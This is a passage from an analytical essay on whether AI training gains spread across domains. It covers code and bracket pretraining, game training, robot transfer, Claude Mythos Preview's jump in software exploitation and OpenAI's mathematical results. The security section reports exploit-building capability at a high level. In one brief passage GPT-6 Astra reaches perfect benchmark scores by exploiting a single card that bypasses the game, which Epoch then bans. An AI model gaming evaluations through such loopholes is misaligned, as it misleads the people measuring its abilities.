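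It's hard to say how these results would carry over to the most capable models. Larger models may share more internal features between domains, which would make transfer easier. They may also have fewer unused abilities for training to bring out, which would make gains smaller. Hassid and colleagues describe leading developers' later training as covering thousands of tasks and hundreds of billions of tokens, while most of the experiments here used between 1,000 and 50,000 problems from one domain. Leading developers have published little about the effects of training their largest models on a single domain.

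These experiments are also limited by their heavy use of Qwen models, which respond differently to this kind of training than Gemma, Llama and OLMo do. Researchers outside Alibaba also don't know everything in Qwen's pretraining data. If a Qwen model gets better at coding after being trained on maths, it may be drawing on code in its pretraining data. To rule this out, researchers would need to control a model's pretraining data and keep the test domain out of it.

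## Experiments with pretraining data, games and robots

Researchers can control a model's training data by pretraining it themselves, for example once with computer code and once without. Pretraining is expensive, so these models are usually small, with at most a few billion parameters.

### Adding code to pretraining

Developers have long suspected that training on code helps models reason, because a program sets out its steps in a strict order. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) compared a 2.6-billion-parameter model pretrained on text and code with a text-only model of the same size. The model trained on code did better on most reasoning tasks, including many unrelated to programming. But the text-only model came from an earlier project, so other differences in the data may have contributed.

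In 2024, Aryabumi and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison with models of 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They kept the total amount of data fixed, so code replaced some of the text. Adding code improved reasoning in prose by up to 8.2% and general knowledge by up to 4.2%, far less than the twelvefold rise in coding performance. These are relative gains, so an 8.2% improvement would raise a score of 50 to about 54.

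When the total amount of training data is fixed, adding code means removing text, so a lower score might come from the missing text. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) therefore also tested mixtures that kept all the text and added code. More code helped with mathematics and with tasks that require strictly structured answers. It could also make models worse at tasks that depend on grammar or knowledge of the world, which seems inconsistent with the gain in knowledge that Aryabumi and colleagues found.

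*DeepSeekMath* (2024) further trained a small model on 400 billion tokens of code, 150 billion tokens of mathematics, or both. The table shows percentage scores on school word problems and competition problems, first when the model answered directly and then when it could write and run a Python program.

| Further training | School, direct | Competition, direct | School, Python | Competition, Python |
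|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Code | 5.9 | 3.6 | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Mathematics | 20.5 | 13.1 | 11.4 | 6.5 |
| Code, then mathematics | 21.9 | 15.3 | 17.4 | 9.4 |
| Code and mathematics mixed | 17.6 | 12.1 | 19.7 | 13.5 |

Training on code alone did little for the direct answers. Training on code before mathematics raised the two direct scores by 1.4 and 2.2 points compared with training on mathematics alone, but mixing the two lowered both scores. When the model could use Python, training on code helped more than training on mathematics. Much of the benefit of code for mathematics may therefore come from using programming as a tool to solve mathematical problems, which a model can only do if it can run its programs.

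The structure of code seems to matter more than its meaning. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned models on altered versions of the same code and found that disrupting its structure generally hurt performance more than changing its meaning. If structure is what transfers, data with no meaning might also help.

### Training on brackets before text

*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (2025) tested this by training models on strings of brackets before any ordinary text. In one of these artificial languages, brackets must close in the reverse of the order in which they opened, so ([]) is allowed and ([)] is not. In another, different kinds of bracket may cross, but each must still close. To predict the next symbol, a model has to keep track of which brackets are open, much as a reader of a long sentence has to remember the subject until they reach the verb.

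Training first on either language prepared models for English better than training on an equal amount of extra English. With this first stage, a model with 1 billion parameters could predict text as accurately as one trained without it on about 1.6 billion tokens, while using a third fewer tokens. Starting with brackets, unlike starting with ordinary text, also made models better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

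The researchers trained models on between 30 million and 260 million tokens of brackets, and past a certain point more brackets made the models worse at learning English. Some other artificial data didn't help at all, so the benefit didn't come just from training the network on something before English. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) extended the idea to data from other simple algorithms. Different kinds of data improved different skills, and the benefits remained after fine-tuning on practical tasks.

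This is unusually clear evidence of far transfer, because strings of brackets contain no English that a model could have memorised. But training on brackets only reduced the amount of text the model needed afterwards. A model that has seen only brackets can't read a sentence and, as Baxter's formula would suggest, still needs a great deal of text to learn. The saving may also matter less at commercial scale. A third of 1.6 billion tokens is about half a billion, which would be negligible to a developer who trains on trillions, unless the saving grows with the size of the training run.

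### Whether games improve reasoning

Researchers can also use games to train a model on something far from the subject they test. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 100 games drawn as grids of text characters. They trained other copies on mathematics or coding problems with the same method. They then tested every copy on 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles and exercises.

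| Training | Reasoning Gym score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.04% |
| Coding | 58.98% |
| Mathematics | 62.29% |
| Games | 63.48% |

The copy trained on games scored 1.19 percentage points higher than the one trained on mathematics (95% interval, 0.38 to 2.02). It led in algebra and in problems about networks, while the mathematics copy led in geometry. However, Reasoning Gym includes games of its own, which gives game training an advantage. The results on competition mathematics and on repairing real software were inconclusive. Because such different kinds of training produced gains, some of the improvement may be elicitation, or better use of the 32,000 tokens that each model had for its answer.

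Other studies report gains on mathematics tests. In *LogicPuzzleRL* (2025), training a model on seven logic games together raised its average mathematics score from 44.51% to 48.17%. Copies trained on a single game did worse. The best of them, trained on a game in which the player fills in a grid from number clues, reached 46.82%, while the one trained on zebra puzzles fell to 43.95%. Training on a variety of games therefore seems to help, although the combined model may also have had more training in total.

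Models can also learn by playing against copies of themselves. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained models this way on games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, then tested them on mathematics and science without further training. It showed the original model a few worked examples before its tests, which was sensible because base models often lose marks for the form of their answers. *Stratagem* (2026) points out that a reward for winning encourages a trick that works only in one game as much as it encourages careful reasoning. It added a reward for reasoning that didn't depend on the particular game, and reported improvements in mathematics and coding, especially on competition problems.

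Creus Castanyer and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which training on Tetris or a box-pushing puzzle improved a model's play in other games and its scores in planning and simulated online shopping. This is a better result than the inconsistent transfer between negotiation games, but the tasks share a format in which a model observes a situation, acts and observes again.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

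ARC-AGI-3 tests models on game-like environments that come without instructions. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1%. GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard software and 99.9% with OpenAI's own, as the software developer Simon Willison reported. OpenAI's software preserved the model's reasoning between requests, so the model could build on its earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra kept track of objects, rules and unfinished plans in a compact shorthand it had made up.

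Epoch AI built EBR-bench to test whether models improve at an unfamiliar game through practice. It uses Earthborne Rangers, a card-based board game obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it. A model receives the rules, plays the opening part of the game repeatedly and can keep notes between attempts. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) found no improvement over 30 playthroughs in July. The models scored far below an experienced human player, who completed 20 of the 21 objectives.

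The models' main weakness was tactical. Threats in the game cause "fatigue", which removes cards from the player's deck, and a day ends when the deck runs out. An expert loses about 0.6 cards per round this way, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 and a player who moves at random loses 3.5. The models also tried few different decks, although the strongest deck might score twice as much as the weakest. A written strategy guide helped them complete only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, so poor note-taking was only part of the problem. A more detailed guide later helped more. Epoch AI concluded that models were still fairly limited by what they had trained on.

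That conclusion was soon out of date. Epoch AI reported that by October, GPT-6 Astra had achieved a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one card that bypasses much of the game. The best human player in Epoch AI's trials had used the same card. Epoch AI then banned the card so that scores would again depend on a wider range of skills.

Epoch AI separates learning from initial skill by comparing a model's best score after eight practice games with its best score without practice. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with practice in one setting, and that other leading models gained two or three. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 later improved almost as much as people did. If anything, the comparison favours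 people, because their improvement is measured from their first two games, which they knew would not be scored.

A model that learns from practice can become competent in a domain its developers never trained it on, which would make gains spread even if transfer during training were weak. This ability seems to be improving fast. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench*, which measures how agents improve over very long tasks, found that their learning speed doubled roughly every three months. Still, developers could have trained models on similar games after EBR-bench came out. Results from better-known games are even harder to interpret. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reported win rates above 90% at the card game's easiest setting and up to 20% at its hardest, only a few months after leading models could barely beat it. People have written a great deal about the game online, so pretraining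 may have taught the models much of what they needed.

### From one robot body to another

Two robot arms with different joints need different movements to pick up the same cup, so data from one might not help train the other. Open X-Embodiment, a project that began publishing its work in 2023, pooled data from many laboratories to test whether it would. The collection holds about a million recorded attempts at tasks by 22 types of robot, according to the website Live in the Future.

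For robots with little data, a model trained on data pooled from all the robots succeeded about 50% more often than their laboratories' own methods. For robots with plenty of data, only a much larger model benefited from pooling. The smaller model apparently lacked the capacity to learn from all the robots without getting worse at controlling some of them.

By 2026, some skills could transfer to a robot that had never practised them. *π0.7* (2026) describes a general robot model from the company Physical Intelligence. The Decoder reported that the model folded T-shirts on a two-armed industrial robot with an 80% success rate, though the company had collected no folding data on that robot. The model had been trained on data from other robots folding laundry, so it was adapting a known task to a new body. Earlier versions also transferred some skills, mostly between robots with similar bodies.

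Gains can also transfer to new tasks and simulators, though unevenly across skills. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) used reinforcement learning on three sets of tasks for a simulated one-armed robot. On a fourth set of longer tasks, which the model had not trained on, its success rate rose from 0.4% to 39.0%. In a different simulator with a two-armed robot, the same training raised its success rate at picking up objects from 10.7% to 39.9%, but at lining up blocks only from 13.0% to 17.0%.

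A general language model can carry skills between robots without retraining. In *Alignment Drives Reuse* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled robots through a library of reusable skills developed on four robot bodies. It succeeded on 88.5% of tasks with those bodies and 74.0% with a new one. Other language models had very uneven success with the same library, so how well the skills worked still depended on the model choosing between them.

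### From human video to robots

Video of people doing housework is much cheaper to collect than robot data. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) tested whether robots could learn from it. They started with π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The robot already had data on similar tasks, but the new home, objects or task appeared only in video from people who wore cameras for three to five hours per task.

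| What was new to the robot | Task | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | Tidying a spice rack | 32% | 71% |
| Home | Tidying a dresser | 25% | 50% |
| Objects | Clearing a table | 53% | 63% |
| Task | Sorting eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

The homes were new to the robot, but people had filmed themselves in the same rooms. To improve, the model still had to convert human hand movements into gripper movements. Human video worked nearly as well as a similar amount of the robot's own data for the egg and dresser tasks, but the robot's data worked much better for clearing a table.

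Kareer and colleagues then varied the pretraining. Models gained nothing from human video when pretrained on none or only a quarter of the company's range of robot scenes and tasks, but gained substantially when pretrained on three-quarters or more. Adding data from other types of robot increased the benefit. The model's internal activity for human and robot data also became more alike as the variety grew. This is some of the best evidence that transfer grows with the breadth of training, although it comes from four tasks, and the models with more varied pretraining were probably trained on more data as well.

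*EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) held the robot data fixed and varied only the amount of human video, from 1% to 100% of about 1,850 hours. On recorded movements of a real two-handed robot, errors in predicting where the wrist would move fell by about a fifth, but errors in predicting wrist rotation and finger positions showed no consistent improvement. In simulated kitchen tasks, success rose from 38.3% to 43.8% for one type of model and from 39.6% to 45.4% for another. Those gains amount to 13 or 14 more successes in 240 attempts, and either one, taken alone, could be due to chance.

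Variety seemed to help here as well. Models trained on a single collection of human video had 2.8 to 5.7 times the wrist error of models trained on a similar amount from several collections. But Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the robot data also differed in this comparison, so variety may not explain the whole gap.

### Whether physical skill follows from skill with text

Better general models tend to control robots better. In *META-Robot* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 45% of tasks in a robot-control test, compared with about 32% for Gemini 3 Pro, an older general model. A model that understands an instruction and can plan the steps has already solved part of the problem. But OpenAI may also have trained Astra on robotics, which could explain some of the difference.

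Experiments that vary the robot data give a clearer answer. When Kareer and colleagues skipped robot pretraining, their model could not make use of the human videos, even though it kept everything it had learned from images and text on the web. From that data it had learned what a spice rack is and where the jars belong, but not how to move an arm. The finger movements in *EgoStudy* also suggest that fine physical control needs its own data. A human hand and a robot hand can follow nearly the same path to a cup, but they have to grip it differently, and errors in tracking human fingers on video make the grip even harder to learn.

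## Abilities reported to have appeared without targeted training

Controlled experiments rarely cover the largest models, so the main evidence on transfer in these models comes from their developers, who sometimes report that a model became good at something they had not trained it to do. Anthropic claimed this about computer security in April 2026, and OpenAI claimed it about mathematics in May. Outsiders have confirmed that both models have these abilities, but they can't confirm where the abilities came from because neither company has published what it trained its model on.

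### Claude Mythos Preview's security skills

Attacking software takes two skills. One is finding a weakness in a program, known as a *vulnerability*. The other is building an *exploit*, which uses a vulnerability to make the program do something it shouldn't. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, was good at finding vulnerabilities but almost never managed to exploit them.

Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that Anthropic announced on April 7, was much better than Opus 4.6 at exploiting software vulnerabilities in two tests. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that used vulnerabilities in an old version of the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the test with Mythos Preview, the model produced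 181 working exploits and got part of the way on 29 more. In the other test, Anthropic ran its models on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst failure they could cause on a five-level scale, from a simple crash to full control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and never got higher, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth level on ten targets.

Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to have these skills. They attribute the skills to general improvements in "code, reasoning, and autonomy", which they say also made the model much better at repairing vulnerabilities.

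Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), also found a clear advance. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level security tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

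The advance looks much larger in some of these results than in others. The number of working Firefox exploits rose about ninetyfold, but the average number of steps in the network attack rose by only 38%. A likely reason is that an exploit is worthless until every part of it works. Suppose that building one takes 20 steps in a row, and a model gets each step right 77% of the time. Its chance of getting all 20 right is 0.77²⁰, or about 0.5%. If its success rate on each step rises to 96%, that chance becomes 0.96²⁰, or about 44%. Errors per step fall by more than four-fifths, which is a big improvement but far less dramatic than the final score suggests. The blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in the April 2026 blog post *Claude Mythos #3*, made the similar point that any steady progress looks sudden if the test counts only tasks above a certain difficulty.

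The suddenness of the jump is therefore weak evidence about its cause. Either gradual gains in coding or training on security tasks could have produced it.

### Whether Anthropic trained the model on security

The main rival explanation, which is speculation from outside Anthropic, is that the company used reinforcement learning to train Mythos Preview directly on security tasks, and that this produced most of the gain. Security suits this method because a computer can easily check whether an attack has worked, and there is plenty of open-source software to practise on. Anthropic already had tools for training coding agents, and it could have adapted security tests from its safety work.

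The gains were also uneven, which supports this explanation. They were enormous in security, substantial in coding and smaller in most other areas. Larger pretraining runs usually improve many abilities modestly. A much larger gain in one ability more often comes from reinforcement learning on that kind of task, as with competition mathematics and coding in 2025.

But even this explanation involves some transfer. Reinforcement learning can reward a model only when it succeeds, so a model that always fails at building exploits learns nothing from trying. On the rival account, coding skill gave the model its first successes. The two sides therefore disagree about how much of the gain came from coding and how much from practice at security.

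The two explanations also lead to different predictions. If the skills came from general improvements, other developers' models should become good at security once they reach the same level in coding and reasoning, even without security training. If the skills came from security training, smaller models that get the same training should catch up on security while remaining worse at most other things. Supporters of the security-training explanation expected openly available models to reach a similar level within about a year, by April 2027. Such a result would show that security training is enough to produce these skills, although Anthropic's model might still have gained them another way.

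According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), some outside tests used an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good at security as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The version that companies received in April was much stronger. If both versions came from the same pretraining run, which seems likely, the improvement must have come from later training rather than from size or pretraining. That training could have been general practice at long coding tasks or practice at security.

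### How far ahead of the trend the model was

Epoch AI used a modified version of the method behind its general capabilities index to combine about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building, into a single index. On this security index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

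If general improvements explain the jump, Mythos Preview should also have been well ahead on general indices, but the evidence on this is mixed. Anthropic calculates its own version of Epoch AI's general index, including benchmarks that are not public. Its earlier models follow a steady trend on that version, and Mythos Preview is clearly above the trend. The technology writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's results to Epoch AI's public scale and found that earlier Claude models had been well below OpenAI's, while Mythos Preview was only narrowly ahead of OpenAI's. On this analysis, there was no general acceleration across the industry. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, questioned whether the analysis was meaningful. *Claude Mythos #3* accepts the comparison with OpenAI, but argues that Mythos Preview still broke the trend for Claude models, partly because it was larger than its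 predecessors.

If Naam is right, Mythos Preview's lead was larger in security than in general capability, as the rival explanation predicts. But spillover could also produce this difference if security depends heavily on coding and coding improved more than most other abilities. The two leads also measure different things, since one compares the model with a trend over time and the other with a competitor's models. A better test would use many earlier models to estimate how much security scores usually rise with coding scores, then check whether Mythos Preview was better at security than its coding scores would predict.

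The model also improved in areas with little connection to security. Its score rose from 75.1% to 89% on a test of reading scientific figures, from 83% to 93% on a test of finding items on a computer screen, and from 83.7% to 86.9% on a test of searching the web. It closed more than half of the gap to a perfect score on the first two tests and about a fifth on the third. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, objected that the model was no better at biology than the previous one and was "tuned to particular things". The gains in reading figures and screens suggest that any such tuning covered more than security.

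Progress was also uneven within security, where Epoch AI found strong evidence of gains in building exploits but much weaker evidence of gains in finding vulnerabilities. Across 21 large organisations that used Mythos Preview, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Some of that increase may have come from a much bigger search, because Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use to companies that wanted to check their software. In curl, which had already been heavily checked, including with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. AISLE, a security company, reported that some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had presented as examples.

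This pattern doesn't clearly favour either explanation. Earlier models were already good at finding vulnerabilities, so there was less room for improvement, whatever the new model had trained on.

Even if Anthropic's account is correct, the case is weak evidence that gains spread across all domains, because security is one of the domains closest to coding. A model that can read a large program, work out how it behaves and test its guesses by running it has most of what it needs to find and exploit mistakes in it. Spillover from coding to security could greatly increase what a system can do, but it would not imply that gains in coding also improve a model's performance in medicine or law.

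### A geometry problem and a general-purpose model

Mathematics offers a different test, because the claim concerns a whole model rather than one of its skills. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Placing the points in a line gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found that a grid with a carefully chosen spacing does better, with about

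*n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*)

pairs, where *C* is a constant. As *n* grows, log log *n* also grows, though extremely slowly, so the exponent gets closer and closer to 1. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could avoid this.

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by showing that for infinitely many values of *n*, some arrangement has at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Mathematicians have known since 1984 that the exponent can't be higher than 4/3, so the largest possible exponent is between 1.014 and 4/3.

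OpenAI (2026) announced the result in *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* and credited it to a new general-purpose reasoning model. According to OpenAI, the model was not trained specifically for mathematics, set up to search through proof strategies, or aimed at this problem. The problem was one of a collection of Erdős's problems on which OpenAI was testing the model.

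The proof uses knowledge from one area of mathematics to solve a problem in another. It replaces the number system behind Erdős's grid with more complicated ones from algebraic number theory. Specialists in that subject knew the tools well but were surprised that the tools could be used to answer a question about distances between points. The proof shows that the model could connect distant parts of mathematics, but it is weaker evidence of transfer in the strict sense, because a model pretrained on the mathematical literature has presumably read about both areas.

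*But Dumbo could already fly?*, a 2026 essay, argues that the result is also weak evidence of progress between models. To establish that the new model had a new ability, OpenAI would have had to show that earlier models lacked it. Soon after the announcement, the mathematician Xiao Ma got GPT-5.5 Pro, which was already on sale, to find the same disproof. Ma told the model that the conjecture was known to be false, asked for several profound ideas, and then asked it to develop one of them. Noam Brown, who leads OpenAI's reasoning team, replied that the new model made such discoveries easier.

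Ma's hint was a large one, since most people who had worked on the problem believed the conjecture. But the objection matters for spillover, because if an older model already had most of the ability, OpenAI's latest training did not create it, and the discovery isn't evidence that a gain made elsewhere spread to mathematics. OpenAI may simply have been the first to try a strong model on enough problems. The essay raises the same possibility about Mythos Preview, because few people had previously spent so much on looking for vulnerabilities.

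The essay also asked why many more mathematical problems weren't being solved if existing models were so close, and less than five months later many more were being solved.

### Hundreds of results at once

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model, with results on 372 open problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so the model produced a publishable result on about 9%. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs soon afterwards.

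*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the results cover most broad areas of mathematics. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved, which is about 6% of the problems it tried, and the model solved special cases of another 27%. For 42%, the release included a complete proof that a computer had checked in Lean. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, which a model can sometimes find by trying many possibilities. Most of the others were general proofs.

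As far as OpenAI has described its method, most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took an average of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its most powerful subscription service. Leech and colleagues point out that one of the most important results, on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, did not come from the standard procedure. OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

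Success in so many areas of mathematics is strong evidence that the model is broadly capable within the subject, because OpenAI could hardly have trained it separately or built special software for each of 372 unsolved problems. But all of these problems belong to one domain, and good results in number theory and geometry don't show how well the model does in medicine.

The day after the release, Marcus (2026) objected in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that OpenAI had not explained the model's design, its training or the procedure it followed. He concluded that nobody outside the company could tell how well the results would generalise beyond mathematics. In his view, the system might be a real step towards general intelligence, or it might be a clever use of Lean and artificially generated problems, "with no generality whatsoever", in a subject where a computer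 can check the answers.

Marcus wrote that the failure rate was unknown, but it can be roughly estimated from the figure of about 4,000 attempted problems. There is also evidence that the model doesn't need Lean to find proofs. In its October statement, OpenAI linked the model to the one that had solved the Navier–Stokes problem a month earlier, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026), a group of AI agents found that proof in about 88 hours, and a different model, GPT-6 Astra, then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean. This weakens Marcus's second possibility but doesn't rule it out, because Lean may still have supplied rewards during training.

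The best argument for generality is that these proofs require skills that are useful elsewhere. When OpenAI announced the geometry result, it argued that a model that can keep a complicated argument coherent and connect distant ideas should also be useful in biology, physics, engineering and medicine. Controlled experiments give this some support. Small models trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning often improved at science and coding, though much less than at mathematics. A model that can write a long proof in ordinary language has probably also learned something about reasoning in ordinary language.

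That makes some spread likely, but it doesn't show how much. OpenAI's October statement gave no scores from other domains, so Marcus was right that the release couldn't settle the question. Outsiders can test a model on law or biology only once they have access to it. Good scores would then be evidence that the model's abilities are broad, but not that they transferred from training in other domains.

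Mathematical results can also help other fields without any transfer between a model's skills. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but expected people who understood the new ideas to find some eventually. That benefit would come from the proofs themselves, even if the model that wrote them could do nothing else.

### "Not built for this task" and "no relevant training data"

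In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model earned a gold-medal score on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Scientific American reported that it solved five of the six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours each, without tools or internet access. OpenAI described the model as a general-purpose reasoning system that had not been specifically trained on olympiad tasks. According to The Decoder, experts responded that, without details of its training, they couldn't tell how far the result would generalise to other fields.

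Much of the disagreement comes from reading too much into statements that a model is general-purpose or was not trained specifically for some domain. A general-purpose model can still have had a great deal of training in one domain. If a developer trains a model on ten million tasks, a million of which are mathematics problems, it can truthfully call the model general-purpose and say it was not trained specifically for mathematics. But the model's skill at mathematics would not be evidence of transfer, because it could have come from the million problems.

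| Statement | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The developer did not aim the model at this problem | A special set-up for the problem | Practice on many similar problems |
| The model was not trained specifically for mathematics | A model built only or mainly for mathematics | A large amount of mathematics among its other training |
| The developer did not explicitly train these security skills | A deliberate effort to teach them | Coding tasks that happened to teach them |
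| Nobody had published the answer | Remembering the answer | Practice on problems of the same kind |

The last row covers some of the most careful tests. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on previously unknown vulnerabilities, because a model can't have memorised something that wasn't in its training data. For the First Proof challenge, mathematicians likewise set ten research questions whose answers they had never published. According to The Stack, OpenAI believed that an unreleased model might have solved five, but its researchers had prompted the model along the way and hadn't kept clear records. Even with perfect records, solving such questions would show only that the model worked out the answers itself, and it may still have been trained on many similar problems.

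Public descriptions of training data are too vague to fill these gaps. In its system card for GPT-5.6, which describes the model and its safety tests, OpenAI says it trained the model on "diverse datasets", which could include almost any amount of mathematics or security material.

Disputes about particular data have been hard to resolve for the same reason. In January 2025, it emerged that OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions in the FrontierMath benchmark, whose creation it had funded. Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, had held back a set of problems for independent tests. OpenAI had also agreed not to train on the material, but only verbally, according to Fortune (2025).

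A more serious dispute followed the Navier–Stokes proof. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and had entered drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In an account quoted by Willison, Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions. He says OpenAI replied that the model did not look up user data, but did not answer a second question about training. Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI denied all the allegations about the proof's origins. Nothing in the public record shows that the model trained on Buckmaster's drafts. But a general-purpose model could still have trained on highly relevant material, and outsiders cannot check whether it did.

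Developers' statements about how they trained their models are good evidence for what they literally say. Developers know far more about the training than anyone else, and a false statement could do them serious harm if an employee exposed it. The statements are much weaker evidence that nothing in the training was relevant to the ability, because developers also have reasons to choose their words carefully. A general-purpose model is easier to sell than a specialised one, and few companies would want to advertise that they had trained a model to attack software.

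### What developers could disclose

Several disclosures would help to distinguish spillover from targeted training:

- **The mix of later training.** A developer could publish the share of tasks, and of computing power, that went to each domain. For Mythos Preview, the most useful figure would be the number of tasks that rewarded the model for finding or exploiting a vulnerability. If there were none, direct training could not explain the jump.
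- **Scores during training.** Developers save copies of a model as it trains. If they tested these copies on security, they could see whether the scores rose along with coding or only once security tasks were added. The gap between the early and April versions of Mythos Preview would be a good place to start.
- **A version trained without the domain.** The developer would repeat the later training with every security or mathematics task removed. Any improvement that remained would have to come from other training, or from what the model had learned in pretraining. This would be the most convincing test, but also the most expensive, so a developer might have to run it on a smaller model.
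- **Results for older models with the same effort.** Earlier models would get the same problems, prompts and budget. This would show whether the ability was new, which has to be settled before anyone can ask what caused it.
- **Scores in neglected domains.** Outsiders could choose domains before seeing any results, and the developer could state how much it had worked on each one. Large gains in the domains it had ignored would be much better evidence of a totalising gain than another success in coding or mathematics.

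Companies will be reluctant to publish some of this, since competitors could copy a successful mix of training tasks. They could instead show it to outside reviewers who agree to report only the conclusions. Anthropic has done something similar for its claim that human researchers, not AI systems, were responsible for the advances behind Mythos Preview. It considered the details too sensitive to publish but gave more of them to external reviewers, according to the company's own account in *Claude Mythos #3*. The same reviewers could have checked whether the training included security tasks.

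## How uneven AI performance is across kinds of work

The unevenness of an AI system's abilities, or jaggedness, is evidence about how gains spread. Outsiders can measure it by testing a model on different kinds of work, even though they rarely know what the developer trained it on. If every advance raised performance everywhere, it would be hard to explain why one domain kept falling further behind the rest. Jaggedness is therefore stronger evidence that gains don't spread everywhere if the weak domains are also improving slowly.

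Suppose a model can handle coding tasks that take a person 100 minutes but computer-use tasks that take only 2 minutes, and that both lengths double every four months. Computer use needs between five and six doublings to reach 100 minutes, so it is about two years behind, and it will stay that far behind as long as both keep doubling at that rate. This pattern is compatible with the strong claim that every domain improves together from a single cause, because one advance could be improving both domains from different starting points.

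If computer-use tasks instead doubled in length only every 20 months, then after two years they would be 2.3 times as long as before, and the coding tasks would be 64 times as long. The gap between them would have grown from 50-fold to about 1,400-fold. That pattern would be much harder to attribute to a single cause.

### Measuring tasks by the time they take people

Comparing domains requires a common unit, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The human time indicates how difficult a task is, not how long the model spends on it. When models succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of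 Frontier AI Models*.

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs each model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a task takes a person and *h* is the model's time horizon,

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(*β* log₂(*t*/*h*)))

The number *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. It averages about 0.6 on METR's tasks, so doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a two-hour horizon would succeed on about 35% of four-hour tasks and about 80% of 24-minute tasks.

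The time a task takes people is an imperfect guide to how hard it is for a model. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Almost all of these tasks were in software engineering, machine learning or computer security, so GPT-5's performance was uneven even within a narrow range of work.

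### Horizons in different domains

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the method to nine existing benchmarks and to Tesla's self-driving software.

| Kind of work | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer by sight | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
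| Self-driving | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |

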